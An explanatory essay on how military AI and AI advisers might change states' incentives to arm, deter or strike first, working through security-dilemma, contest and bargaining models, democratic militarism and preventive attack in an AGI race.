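# AI, military build-up and threat assessment: would AI change why states arm, and would AI advisers judge threats better than people?

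## The two questions and the terms they need

Armed forces build artificial intelligence (AI) into drones, sensors and command networks, which changes what those forces can do and what they cost. Governments have also begun to introduce it into the offices where officials decide how much force to keep and when to use that force. Most research on military AI concerns the conduct of war, particularly weapons that select their own targets. Fewer studies examine the decisions to arm and to go to war.

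A government learns that a neighbour is fielding large numbers of AI-run drones and missile batteries, but does not know what the neighbour intends. The head of government asks the defence staff what to do, and an aide gives the same question and intelligence file to a language model, an AI system that produces text. The staff and the model each return an assessment and a recommendation, such as buying similar forces, strengthening the border, opening talks, or striking before the new units are ready.

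The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the neighbour's AI-run forces give this government a new reason to arm or to strike. This question would arise even if all the government's advisers were human. The second is whether the language model judges the neighbour better or worse than the staff does, and whether its output changes what the head of government decides, which would matter even if the neighbour had bought ordinary tanks. AI could make the situation more dangerous while improving the advice, so evidence on one question does not settle the other.

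Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. AI could be given the power to launch them, which governments have so far shown little wish to allow. It could inform a human decision. Or it could shift the nuclear balance, for example by making an enemy's submarines easier to find, and so change the incentives even of leaders who never consult it.

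### Arming, deterring and striking first

A military build-up is a sustained rise in a state's armed strength, whether or not its budget also rises. If a navy retires one frigate, spends the savings on forty armed drone boats and becomes stronger as a result, that is a build-up even though its spending has not increased.

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect failure or unacceptable harm. NATO, the alliance of North American and European states, tries to deter a Russian attack on the Baltic states by keeping forces in the region and pledging that an attack on one member would bring in the others. The Baltic case is the main application in *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from RAND, an American research organisation. The study stresses that a deterrent step has only the value that the potential attacker sees in it. It also warns that deterrence fails as often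 through an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism, so a show of strength can bring on an attack. It describes the move towards war as a gradual process that can take months or years. An adviser would then have influence less through one dramatic recommendation than through many routine assessments.

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make others less safe, so they arm in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also seize German colonies and trade. British ministers saw that a superior German fleet would expose Britain to invasion, but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

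Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to explain why good intentions do not solve the problem. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and leaves the others with nothing. Similarly, each state would most like neither side to arm, then to arm alone, then for both to arm, and would least like to be the only one unarmed. Both states want the same outcome, but each will arm if it doubts enough that the other will hold back.

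We can calculate how much doubt that takes by giving the four outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, purely for illustration. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If a state caught unarmed would lose a war within days, we might lower the value of that outcome from 1 to −5. The threshold then rises to seven-eighths, so the government should arm unless it is more than 87.5% confident that its neighbour will hold back. This is Jervis's point that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly, and that states which are hard to destroy can safely wait.

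Both questions about AI appear in this sum. AI-run forces may change the values, for instance by making a surprise attack more damaging. An AI adviser may change *p*, the government's estimate of what the neighbour will do. If each state would rather arm alone than share restraint, however, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round, arming is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so better advice about the neighbour's intentions would not change the decision.

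Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including a move from threats to force or from conventional to nuclear weapons. A government that answers a drone patrol near its border by bombing the drones' home base has escalated. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) adds that the rise must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. A government can therefore escalate without knowing it, because its opponent may see a threshold that it does not. HCSS's *Back to the Brink*, from a think tank in The Hague, applies the same concept of escalation to disputes short of war, and counts more than 450 international crises since the First World War, 45% of them without any violence.

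A pre-emptive attack is a strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is imminent. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. A preventive attack is a strike by a state that acts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), the source of both examples, also classes the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive, although the US government of the time called both kinds of attack "preemption". International law generally accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones.

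In RAND's account, leaders considering either kind of attack weigh how certain it is that the enemy will attack and how much better off their state would be if it struck first. That advantage depends on political as well as military effects. In October 1973, Israel decided against a pre-emptive strike on Egypt because the expected diplomatic harm outweighed a considerable military gain.

In the opening case, a strike before the neighbour's units are ready would be preventive, and a strike on the night when they appear to be preparing to fire would be pre-emptive. An adviser considering a pre-emptive strike has to read warning signs within hours or days, while one considering a preventive strike has to forecast relative strength over years. In the theory that treats war as failed bargaining, the case for prevention also depends on whether a rising state could be relied on to keep a deal.

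### What an AI adviser is

Developers train a language model to produce text, first on large amounts of text and then on human or automated feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large number of examples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between them whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, the developer rewards outputs that people prefer or, for mathematics and computer code, outputs that are verifiably correct. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Whatever a model's output implies about rivals and threats comes from the training text, the feedback and the user's request, so nobody needs to write a theory of deterrence into it. Unlike mathematics problems,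 questions about whether a build-up would have provoked a neighbour mostly lack clear right answers that developers could use for feedback.

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives assessments, options or recommendations to the people who make the decision. Militaries and governments use the term "decision-support system" for software that sorts information and proposes options or targets for a human to approve. Erskine and Miller contrast these with systems that act on their own, such as an automated defence that responds to a cyberattack without waiting for an order. The same language model can fill either role. It is an adviser only while a person reads its output and gives the order. If a developer connects it to software tools and sets it to pursue a goal with little supervision, the industry calls it an agent.

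Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the US Defense Department's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that analyses intelligence or ranks courses of action for a commander. They regard that software as a neglected source of error and escalation.

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, lists supporters' hopes for language models, including that they could process more information than people and reach decisions faster. AI also appeals to governments because it might help leaders learn more about what their rivals can do and intend to do. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, see a dilemma here, because a government that relies on AI to reduce its uncertainty about a rival becomes uncertain about whether the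 AI system has failed.

In practice, the difference between advising and deciding can become small. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a leader who accepts every recommendation makes the decision in name only. There is also likely to be more than one AI adviser. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect such bodies to develop their own AI systems, so a president in a crisis might receive several AI assessments that disagree. The opening case is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the defence staff may well have used AI to prepare its own answer.

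### Five abilities, and the goals they serve

The claim that a language model "reasons more strategically" than a defence staff is too vague to test as it stands, but it can be split into testable claims about five abilities.

1. Estimating a rival's capabilities and intentions. Drones can be counted, at least roughly. Intentions are harder, because they are not directly observable and because, as Jervis notes, leaders change and minds change, so that even a correct estimate may not stay correct. A researcher can compare estimates with what events or archives later revealed.
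2. Predicting how the rival will react to one's own moves. If the government buys drones of its own, the neighbour might stop, match the purchase or attack. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) treats "What will the enemy do?" as a question whose uncertainty no system can remove, partly because data about war are scarce. The fair test is whether one adviser's forecasts beat another's.
3. Weighing costs and odds consistently. Here a researcher does not need to know the right answer. The recommendation should stay the same when only the wording of the problem changes, and the case for attacking should weaken when the cost of attacking goes up.
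4. Seeing that one's own arming may look threatening. In 1903 a British army memorandum weighed a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It worked through what would follow if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would, an omission that Jervis thinks strongly biased the analysis. One simple test is whether an adviser puts mutual restraint on the list at all.
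5. Knowing how uncertain one is. Of all the events to which an adviser gives a 70% chance, about 70% should happen. In the arithmetic above, with its threshold of 87.5%, an adviser who reports 95% confidence in the neighbour's restraint when the evidence supports only 80% turns a decision to arm into a decision to hold back. CSET warns that language models can present wrong information with confidence.

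Erskine and Miller would object to the word "abilities", because on their account a language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next and only imitates judgment and understanding. This is a reasonable warning against trusting fluent prose, but it doesn't settle how good the output is. A forecast produced without understanding can still be right more often than a general's, and the tests above score the forecast. A fair comparison must also account for how often leaders and their staffs misjudge threats without AI.

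An adviser could be excellent at all five and still favour either arming or restraint, because its recommendation also depends on the goals it serves. Suppose that two well-calibrated advisers agree on all the facts and both put the chance that the neighbour will hold back at 70%. One values being caught unarmed at 1, as in the first version of the sum, and recommends restraint, while the other values it at −5 and recommends arming. Jervis makes the same distinction for human decision makers, who may agree about the objective situation but differ over how much they would give up for more security. A more skilful adviser may also find more opportunities for a government bent on conquest.

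A language model's goals come partly from the user's instructions and partly from training, and they may not match those of the government that consults it. If a study only counts how often a model recommends force, the count therefore reflects both the model's skill at judging threats and its goals. To separate the two, researchers also need a test such as a problem with a known outcome or a second run with different instructions.

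Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Formal theory can show what would follow if AI made attack cheaper or more decisive, but not whether AI does so. The historical record shows how leaders judged threats when the stakes were real, though mostly without AI. Researchers can make controlled comparisons using wargames, which are structured simulations of a conflict in which players make decisions and see the consequences, or experiments that ask language models to make single decisions. However, performance in these tests may differ from performance in real use, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap". Experiments on people can show whether AI advice influences them, but not whether it would in a real crisis. Budgets record spending, from which motives can only be inferred. The most direct evidence comes from observed use of AI in governments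 and wars, but secrecy keeps it scarce.

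## How cheaper or more decisive force changes a ruler's reasons to arm

A ruler who buys armed force gives up something else, such as roads, tax cuts or payments to supporters. In return, the ruler gets a better chance of winning a war, or a better deal without fighting. AI could lower the price of force, and it could also change how much an advantage in force helps in war or bargaining. A simple model from economics shows why these two changes affect arming differently.

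### Arming as a contest

The economist Gordon Tullock devised the formula behind the model to study people who spend money competing for a prize, such as firms lobbying for a government favour. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same reasoning fits battles, lawsuits and election campaigns. Suppose two states want a province worth *V*. The first buys *a* units of force, the second buys *b*, and each unit costs 1. The first state wins with probability *a*ᵐ/(*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ), and both states pay for their forces whether they win or lose.

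The exponent *m* determines how much an advantage in force raises the chance of victory. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls it the decisiveness parameter. A state with 60 units of force against an opponent's 40 wins 60% of the time if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 1.5, and 77% if *m* is 3. As *m* grows without limit, the larger force's chance of winning approaches 100%.

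Each state keeps buying force until one more unit would add less to its expected winnings than it costs. When the two forces are equal, an extra unit adds *mV*/(4*a*). Setting that equal to the cost of 1 gives *a* = *mV*/4, a result that *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) derives in slightly different notation. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 1, each state spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. A state that cut its spending to 20 while its rival stayed at 25 would save 5, but its chance of winning would drop to 44% and its net gain to 24.4. Raising its spending to 30 would also leave it slightly worse off. If *m* rises to 1.5, each state spends 37.5, but the odds are still even, so each state's net gain falls to 12.5.

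Now suppose that *m* stays at 1 but each unit of force costs half as much. Each state still spends 25, which buys 50 units, twice as many as before. A fall in price alone would therefore produce a military build-up without changing total spending, whereas more decisive outcomes would raise spending too. If both changes came together, each state would spend 37.5 on 75 units, which is three times the force for one and a half times the money.

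Some prices suggest that AI makes force cheaper. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that Replicator, the US programme to field large numbers of autonomous systems, was considering fighter and bomber drones that cost between a hundredth and a tenth as much as the crewed aircraft they could replace. The maker of one of them, the Valkyrie, said it could build several hundred a year at $2 million to $5 million each. But purchase price is an imperfect guide to the cost of force, because a drone that costs a tenth as much as a crewed aircraft may do less than a tenth of the work.

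So far both states have had the same technology. If only one can buy at half price, and *m* is 1, it ends up with 44 units to its rival's 22 and wins two times in three. Yet both budgets fall, from 25 to about 22, because the state that is behind finds extra units a poor investment and the state that is ahead doesn't need to spend as much. In this model, a one-sided AI lead reduces military spending, which recovers when the other side catches up. But the model covers only a single round, and a government that feared the lead would last or grow might react quite differently.

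Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which the prize is everything the two states produce, and every worker who makes weapons is one fewer making goods. In this version a poorer state can match a richer one in arms, because it gains relatively more from seizing goods than from producing them. Hirshleifer named this the paradox of power. If one state has resources of 120 and the other 80, and *m* is 1, each puts 50 into arms, which is 42% of the richer state's resources and 63% of the poorer one's. If *m* rises to 1.5, each puts in 60.

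Differences in civilian productivity also affect how much states arm. Suppose that the two states have equal resources of 100, but one produces twice as many goods from each unit. That state puts 44 into arms, because each weapon means giving up more goods, while its rival puts in 62 and wins 59% of the time. So a state whose offices and factories gained from AI, while its weapons did not, would have a weaker reason to arm than before. This result depends on the winner taking all the goods from both countries, which happens in few modern wars.

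A more serious limit of Tullock's formula is that two unarmed states can never be in equilibrium. Only the ratio of the two forces matters, so if neither state is armed, one that buys a single rifle wins everything. The formula may show how much more states would arm because of AI, but it can't show whether AI would make peaceful, lightly armed neighbours start building up their forces.

In Hirshleifer's alternative, the odds depend on the difference between the two forces. An unarmed state then keeps some chance of holding on to part of the prize, because a victor finds it hard to locate and seize everything. Here the parameter *k* measures decisiveness, and mutual disarmament is stable as long as the prize is worth no more than 4/*k*. With a prize of 100 and *k* at 0.04, neither state gains by arming. If *k* rises to 0.05, the limit falls to 80 and both states have a reason to arm. More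 decisive weapons can therefore end a disarmed peace, as well as make an existing rivalry more expensive. The model also allows one state to give in. If *k* is 0.04 and one ruler values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first buys about 66 units of arms and the second buys none.

Hirshleifer thought the ratio version fitted open battlefields with full information, and the difference version fitted wars with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. If AI-run sensors made it much harder to hide, war might move towards the open-battlefield case, where no state can safely disarm. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* sorts every equilibrium of the difference version into peace, submission, insurgency or war. It identifies better weapons as an important cause of conflict and, less often, as something that ends it.

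None of this shows that AI raises *m* or *k*. AI could raise them if the side with better software regularly found and destroyed the other side's units first, or lower them if cheap drones allowed a small army to stop a large one. As of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these formulas from data on real wars, although economists routinely estimate the formulas that describe factories.

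### Why cheaper war leaves less room for a deal

In the first example, two states that could trust each other to disarm would split the province and keep 50 each instead of 25. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue that the costs of conflict are considerably larger than the losses from market distortions that economists usually focus on. Arming is one of these costs even when nobody fights. A stronger army also brings a better settlement in bargaining, so states would have a reason to arm even if they settled every dispute by negotiation.

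War destroys things that both sides value. Two governments could in principle avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to divide what is in dispute the way a war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) sets out what could stop rational governments from reaching such an agreement.

Suppose that the prize is worth 1, the odds are even and each side would lose 0.2 from fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, to each state. Each state prefers any share above 0.3 to war, so any division giving state A between 0.3 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. If AI-run forces cut the loss from fighting to 0.05 each, war is worth 0.45 to each state, and the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55.

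A narrower range does not cause war by itself, since it still contains deals. Fearon gives two main reasons why governments might fail to reach one. First, each side has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to bluff about both. Second, one side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal, a problem that becomes acute when the balance of power is shifting. Some scholars add a third reason, that the prize cannot be divided, as with a holy site. Fearon gives this less weight because one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions in another dispute.

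The cost of war matters most when states have private information. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.65, perhaps because it has secretly tested its drones, while B believes A's chance is 0.5. If war costs each side 0.2, A will accept any share above 0.45 (0.65 − 0.2) and B will concede up to 0.70 (0.5 + 0.2), so any division between those values satisfies both. If war costs each side only 0.05, A demands at least 0.60 and B offers at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both and the same disagreement leads to war.

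When each side is optimistic about its own chances, a deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the two sides' costs of war added together. At a cost of 0.2 each, the governments can disagree by up to 40 percentage points without fighting. At 0.05 each, they can disagree by only 10. The people who assess threats therefore need to be more accurate when war costs less. An AI adviser could offset the effect of cheaper weapons if it narrowed the gap between the estimates, but it would add to that effect if it gave its government false confidence in those weapons.

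A could not close the gap by telling B about its drones. B would expect A to exaggerate, and if A proved its claim by revealing how the drones worked, B could prepare against them. The gap is probably harder to close when weapons depend on software than it was with battleships, which foreign observers could at least count.

Cheaper war also changes which governments are content with what they have. Suppose A holds 0.4 of the disputed land and each side has an even chance of winning a war for all of it. If war costs each side 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3 to A, so A has no reason to threaten anyone. If the cost drops to 0.05, fighting is worth 0.45, and A can credibly demand more. B may well give way, because both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 to fighting. B then loses land without a war, and its government has a strong reason to arm before the next demand.

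Arming can itself become a cause of war. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list the "costs of peace" among the reasons why rational governments fight. In the contest with *m* at 1.5, each state uses up 37.5 of an expected 50 just to stay level. If it had to do this every year, it might eventually expect to lose less by fighting a war that removed the rival for good.

### Cheap threats and inconclusive wars

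A government that wants a concession usually threatens before it fights, and a threat works only if the target believes it. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, examine how autonomous weapons affect that belief. A challenger is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* is above zero, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* the value it puts on the issue and *c* the losses it expects from war. The target can't observe *v* or *c*, and a challenger that would never fight still gains if its bluff succeeds. Governments therefore back threats with actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. They mobilise troops, which costs money at once, commit themselves in public, which makes backing down embarrassing, or station a small "tripwire" force whose deaths would draw the whole country into the war.

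The effect of autonomous weapons depends on which states face each other. Suppose a strong state faces a weak one over an issue worth 10, with a 90% chance of winning. If it would have to send soldiers and expect losses worth 12, war is worth −3 and it leaves the issue alone. If drones cut those losses to 4, war is worth 5. Its threat to fight is now believable without a tripwire, because the weak state can see how little the strong state would lose by carrying it out. Sterbenz and Trager expect strong states to issue more threats over minor matters as a result. They note that the United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot, whereas it lost a tenth of its aircrew in Vietnam.

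Between states of similar strength, they expect much less to change. Most of the harm a state suffers in such a war comes from enemy attacks on its cities, and buying drones does not remove the enemy's missiles. Sending inexpensive machines towards a nuclear-armed rival would show little about a government's willingness to suffer, so the government would still need to put people at risk to be believed. They add that fast weapons able to disable an opponent could make striking first more attractive, even between equals.

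Overwhelming power can also make a state's closed-door diplomacy less persuasive. Private demands persuade partly because making them is risky, and an overwhelmingly powerful state risks very little. Sterbenz and Trager expect such states to rely more on their reputation for carrying out threats. A reputation can make fighting less necessary, since others learn what a state will fight for, but it also gives both sides a reason to refuse a compromise that would make them look weak. On balance, Sterbenz and Trager think this reliance on reputation makes war more likely.

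Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, is more doubtful about what force can achieve when machines take the risks. Gartzke accepts that governments will then fight more often, but expects the wars to settle less. Fighting ends disputes partly by revealing how much each side is prepared to lose. A state that sends only machines reveals little about that, and may even seem not to care enough to send people, so its opponent has reason to hold out. In 1993 the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw US troops from Somalia, while more than five weeks of bombing in 1991 failed to persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait.

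This is compatible with the argument that threats are credible when they are cheap to carry out, because the two claims concern different beliefs. A weak state may be quite sure that its opponent will use drones and still bet that the opponent will give up once its own people start to die. For the same reason, Gartzke predicts more attacks on civilians. If no soldiers are within reach, anyone who wants to hurt the drone-owning state has to attack other targets, for example through terrorism or by bombing its cities.

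Gartzke's indecisive wars are also compatible with a high *m*. In the contest model, decisiveness means that the stronger force reliably wins the battle and takes the prize. Gartzke worries that the loser may refuse to hand over the prize and build new machines instead. Victory would then last only until the loser rebuilt, and the winner would be tempted to seize or destroy the factories. A government that expected such a war would have reason to invest in production capacity as well as stockpiles, so a count of finished weapons would understate its build-up.

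Both arguments are theoretical, and Gartzke's strongest predictions assume a battlefield with no people on it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that Russia and Ukraine have both used many loitering munitions, which circle an area and dive onto a target, but the two countries have kept fighting with large human armies. Gartzke also recognises that if both sides can predict how many machines they would lose, they should reach a deal instead of fighting, so automation may bring peace to some places while it moves violence to others.

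### Who bears the cost at home

The cost *c* in these models is the cost to a whole country, but the people who decide on war do not bear an equal share of it. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley based his theory of democratic militarism on this difference. Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016) discuss the theory in a roundtable on his book (*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*), and Caverley replies.

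The theory starts from the median voter, the person in the middle of the income scale whose vote decides a close election. Because a few people earn a great deal, the median voter earns less than the average. Under a flat income tax, someone on two-thirds of the average income pays about 67 cents for every dollar per head that the government spends on defence, and this discount grows with inequality. Conscription offers no such discount, because a poorer family's son is as likely to die as a richer one's. When an army replaces soldiers with equipment, the burden shifts from lives to taxes, and the median voter becomes more willing to support a large military and its use.

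Caverley's theory predates today's AI weapons and covers any capital-intensive army. Caverley began work on it during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the United States used 160,000 personnel and 27,000 air-launched weapons. In the later "surge" in Iraq, the number of personnel rose by 28%, while the number of air-dropped munitions rose by 746%. By 2015, the campaign in Syria and Iraq was using about 6.5 weapons for each deployed soldier. Autonomous weapons would extend this shift from soldiers to weapons.

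In Caverley's survey evidence from 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more supportive of higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, poorer respondents were also more supportive of using the military as a tool of foreign policy. Democratic governments responded to threats by devoting a larger share of their defence budgets to equipment. Democracies with highly capitalised armies were more likely to try to change international arrangements by force, but Caverley did not find this pattern among non-democracies. The Monkey Cage's *Income Inequality and Democratic Militarism* (2013), a blog post on an early version, adds that the gap between rich and poor respondents was generally widest in the most unequal countries, although the United States in 2006 was an exception. The post also raises the possibility that poorer voters want other public services even more than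 defence.

The reviewers accept that Caverley has found something important but doubt that the median voter explains it. David Lake points out that the underlying theory, which predicts that poorer majorities will vote for redistribution, has little support in other areas of policy. Sales and payroll taxes fall heavily on ordinary earners, and the rich have other ways to influence governments. Christopher Coyne gives more weight to interest groups. He cites the Global Hawk Block 30 drone, which had operating flaws and which some in the US Air Force suggested dropping, but which stayed in production because its manufacturer lobbied for it. If Coyne is right, a democracy might buy AI weapons because firms want to sell them, whatever voters think about casualties.

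Elizabeth Saunders raises the objection that matters most for AI. Voters pay little attention to foreign policy and tend to follow political leaders, so hawkish survey answers may echo what leaders have said. Caverley distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which voters push for aggressive policies, from a weak version, in which voters with little to lose merely stop restraining the executive. Saunders finds the weak version more plausible. Under that version, democracies would behave less uniformly, depending on who was in office, but would not necessarily become more aggressive. If that is right, robot armies would make the judgement of individual leaders and their advisers more important.

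Pascal Vennesson objects that nobody has shown that voters reason in this way, and that the historical cases are biased towards the theory. Caverley concedes the bias in the cases, which were meant to illustrate the theory, but answers that more realistic voters, who fear losses and misjudge unlikely threats, would probably be even more militaristic. Caverley also stresses that politicians act as though the voter matters. The survey results are therefore decent evidence that income and support for military spending are correlated, but much weaker evidence that replacing soldiers with machines causes that support.

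Simmons-Edler and colleagues apply the casualty argument to AI. They expect autonomous weapons to make offensive war politically easier, so that strong states meet less opposition at home when they attack weak ones, and rivals of equal strength drift into low-level clashes that could grow. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons harm no more civilians than human soldiers would. They worry that wars could become less bloody but more frequent, and that better weapons would make this worse.

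Lake suggests that the theory runs in reverse in autocracies, where rulers and their wealthy supporters can tax or conscript the poor, and so were never much restrained by casualties. Such a ruler may be drawn to machines because they obey, as Heather Roff argued on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog. Autocrats survive by rewarding the people who keep them in power, including the police and soldiers who would have to fire on a crowd. Those people can demand more money, change sides or refuse the order. An autonomous weapon linked to surveillance systems needs no reward and has no loyalties to change, so a ruler could stay in power while pleasing fewer people.

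Roff anticipates the objection that every regime needs institutions, and that the people in them want something in return. Roff replies that the objection can't be tested against history, because every past system of repression has depended on human enforcers. A reader's comment below the post describes a less futuristic version, in which riot-control robots might still need human operators, but the ruler would need fewer of them and could gather them in a few buildings, watched by a small number of armed loyalists. The argument remains a hypothesis about motives, and Roff offers no case of a ruler who bought autonomous weapons for this reason.

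If this argument is correct, it makes threats harder for other states to assess. A ruler might buy ten thousand armed drones to control the capital, but a neighbour would see the drones without knowing their purpose. The neighbour could then arm in response, creating a security dilemma with a domestic cause.

### Robots and public support in Russia

Russia's leaders have said they want machines to do more of the fighting. According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military hopes that drones and robots will be cheap, reduce its losses and lessen its dependence on manpower. It aims to use them more to replace soldiers than to support them, although its technology has lagged behind that of the United States, China and Israel.

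RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, examines both the strategic and the domestic side of the argument. In its game-theoretic model, major powers confront each other over a third country, and autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, reducing the economic cost of war, or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would raise the incentive to attack only marginally.

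In the earlier formula *pv* − *c*, better prospects raise *p*, lower economic costs reduce *c*, and political benefits add to *v*. The effects are uncertain because the defender can respond. If both sides can see that the attacker's odds have improved, the defender may concede more and avoid a war, and if the defender buys the same weapons, this may leave *p* unchanged. The dissertation advises the United States to invest in technology that improves its chance of winning and lowers the cost of mobilising, rather than technology that makes fighting less expensive. It argues that a state that can mobilise easily and expects to win makes a more believable promise to defend a third country, and so deters an attack on it.

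The dissertation also tested Russian public opinion. In its survey scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, and moral arguments had the most influence.

This result counts against one step in the casualty argument, which holds that using machines means fewer soldiers die, that fewer deaths increase public support for war, and that more support leads to more war. If Russians do not become keener on an intervention when robots take part, the second step fails, at least for that public and scenario. The finding doesn't prove that the effect is zero, since a survey can miss a small one. Respondents were also judging a hypothetical war, and might react differently to one with real casualties.

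The result does not address the other reasons to arm either. A Russian leader who expected robots to bring a quicker or cheaper victory would still have a motive to buy them and perhaps to use them, whatever the public thought. Russia is also a poor test of Caverley's theory, which depends on voters who can remove a government. The surveys Caverley cites come from democracies, but they compare richer people with poorer ones and do not show how the same voters would answer if machines replaced the soldiers.

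## Fear of a rival's AI as a reason to arm or strike first

A government may arm or attack because it fears what AI will let its rival do in a few years. Most of the debate about this fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. If one state built such a system first, its economy and weapons might improve too quickly for others to catch up.

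### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

Two governments that agree on each side's odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. The rising state would rather avoid a war now, so it has reason to offer generous terms. But once it is stronger, it can demand new terms, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive attacks.

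A small example shows how large the shift in power has to be. Two states dispute an income of 1 a year, this year and for the next *N* years. A single war would permanently settle who gets it. The declining state would win with probability *p*₁ if it fought now and *p*₂ if it fought later.

Fighting now gives the declining state (*N* + 1)*p*₁ on average, minus the cost of the war. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole income of 1. After that, the rival will concede only what the declining state could gain by fighting later, which is *Np*₂ minus the cost of the war. The cost appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so fighting now is better when

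*N*(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > 1 − *p*₁

The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its odds get worse. The right side is what it gains this year if the rival gives up everything without a fight.

If *p*₁ is 0.6, the right side is 0.4. With one later year, the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 0.4 for war to be worthwhile. With ten, a fall of just over 0.04 is enough.

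Now suppose that *p*₂ is 0.3, *N* is 10 and a war costs the declining state 1. Fighting now yields 11 × 0.6 − 1, or 5.6. Peace yields 1 this year and 10 × 0.3 − 1, or 2, in later years, for a total of 3. The rival would make up the difference to avoid a war, but it can hand over only this year's income, and the declining state cannot rely on the rival's promises about later years.

If war does 6 units of damage to the declining state, perhaps because the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, fighting now yields only 0.6. Peace yields at least 1, even if the declining state gets nothing in later years, so it has no motive for a preventive attack. It might well keep something in those years, because a war would damage the stronger rival too. If the rival also suffered 6 units of damage, a later war would be worth 10 × 0.7 − 6 to the rival, or 1 of the 10 at stake.

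The example assumes that both governments know the odds, value future income as much as present income, and cannot stop the shift except by war. It also assumes that the rising state will use its full strength and that one war would settle the dispute.

### When an attack on a rival's AI would pay

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. Their framework has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well a preventive attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger. Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in full in *Import AI 430*, an issue of an AI newsletter.

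Most of these variables have a counterpart in the example. A decisive shift makes *p*₁ − *p*₂ larger, and a lasting one makes *N* larger. The fourth concerns the assumption that the rising state will exploit its strength. A government that trusted its rival to stay friendly would have no reason to attack, however fast the balance of power was changing.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a government that is behind has time to catch up.

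After analysing three scenarios, they judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for all preventive attacks, including those short of war.

The example points the same way, even though a state that is losing the race looks more desperate than the winner. If AGI has raised a state's chance of winning a war to 0.9, a complete concession by the rival this year adds only 0.1 to what the state could expect from fighting. With ten years to follow, a fall in its chances of just over 0.01 would then be enough to make war the better choice, instead of 0.04. The monopolist may also have new weapons that reduce its losses in an attack, and it knows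 from experience what AGI can do, whereas a state that is behind would have to start a war based on a forecast.

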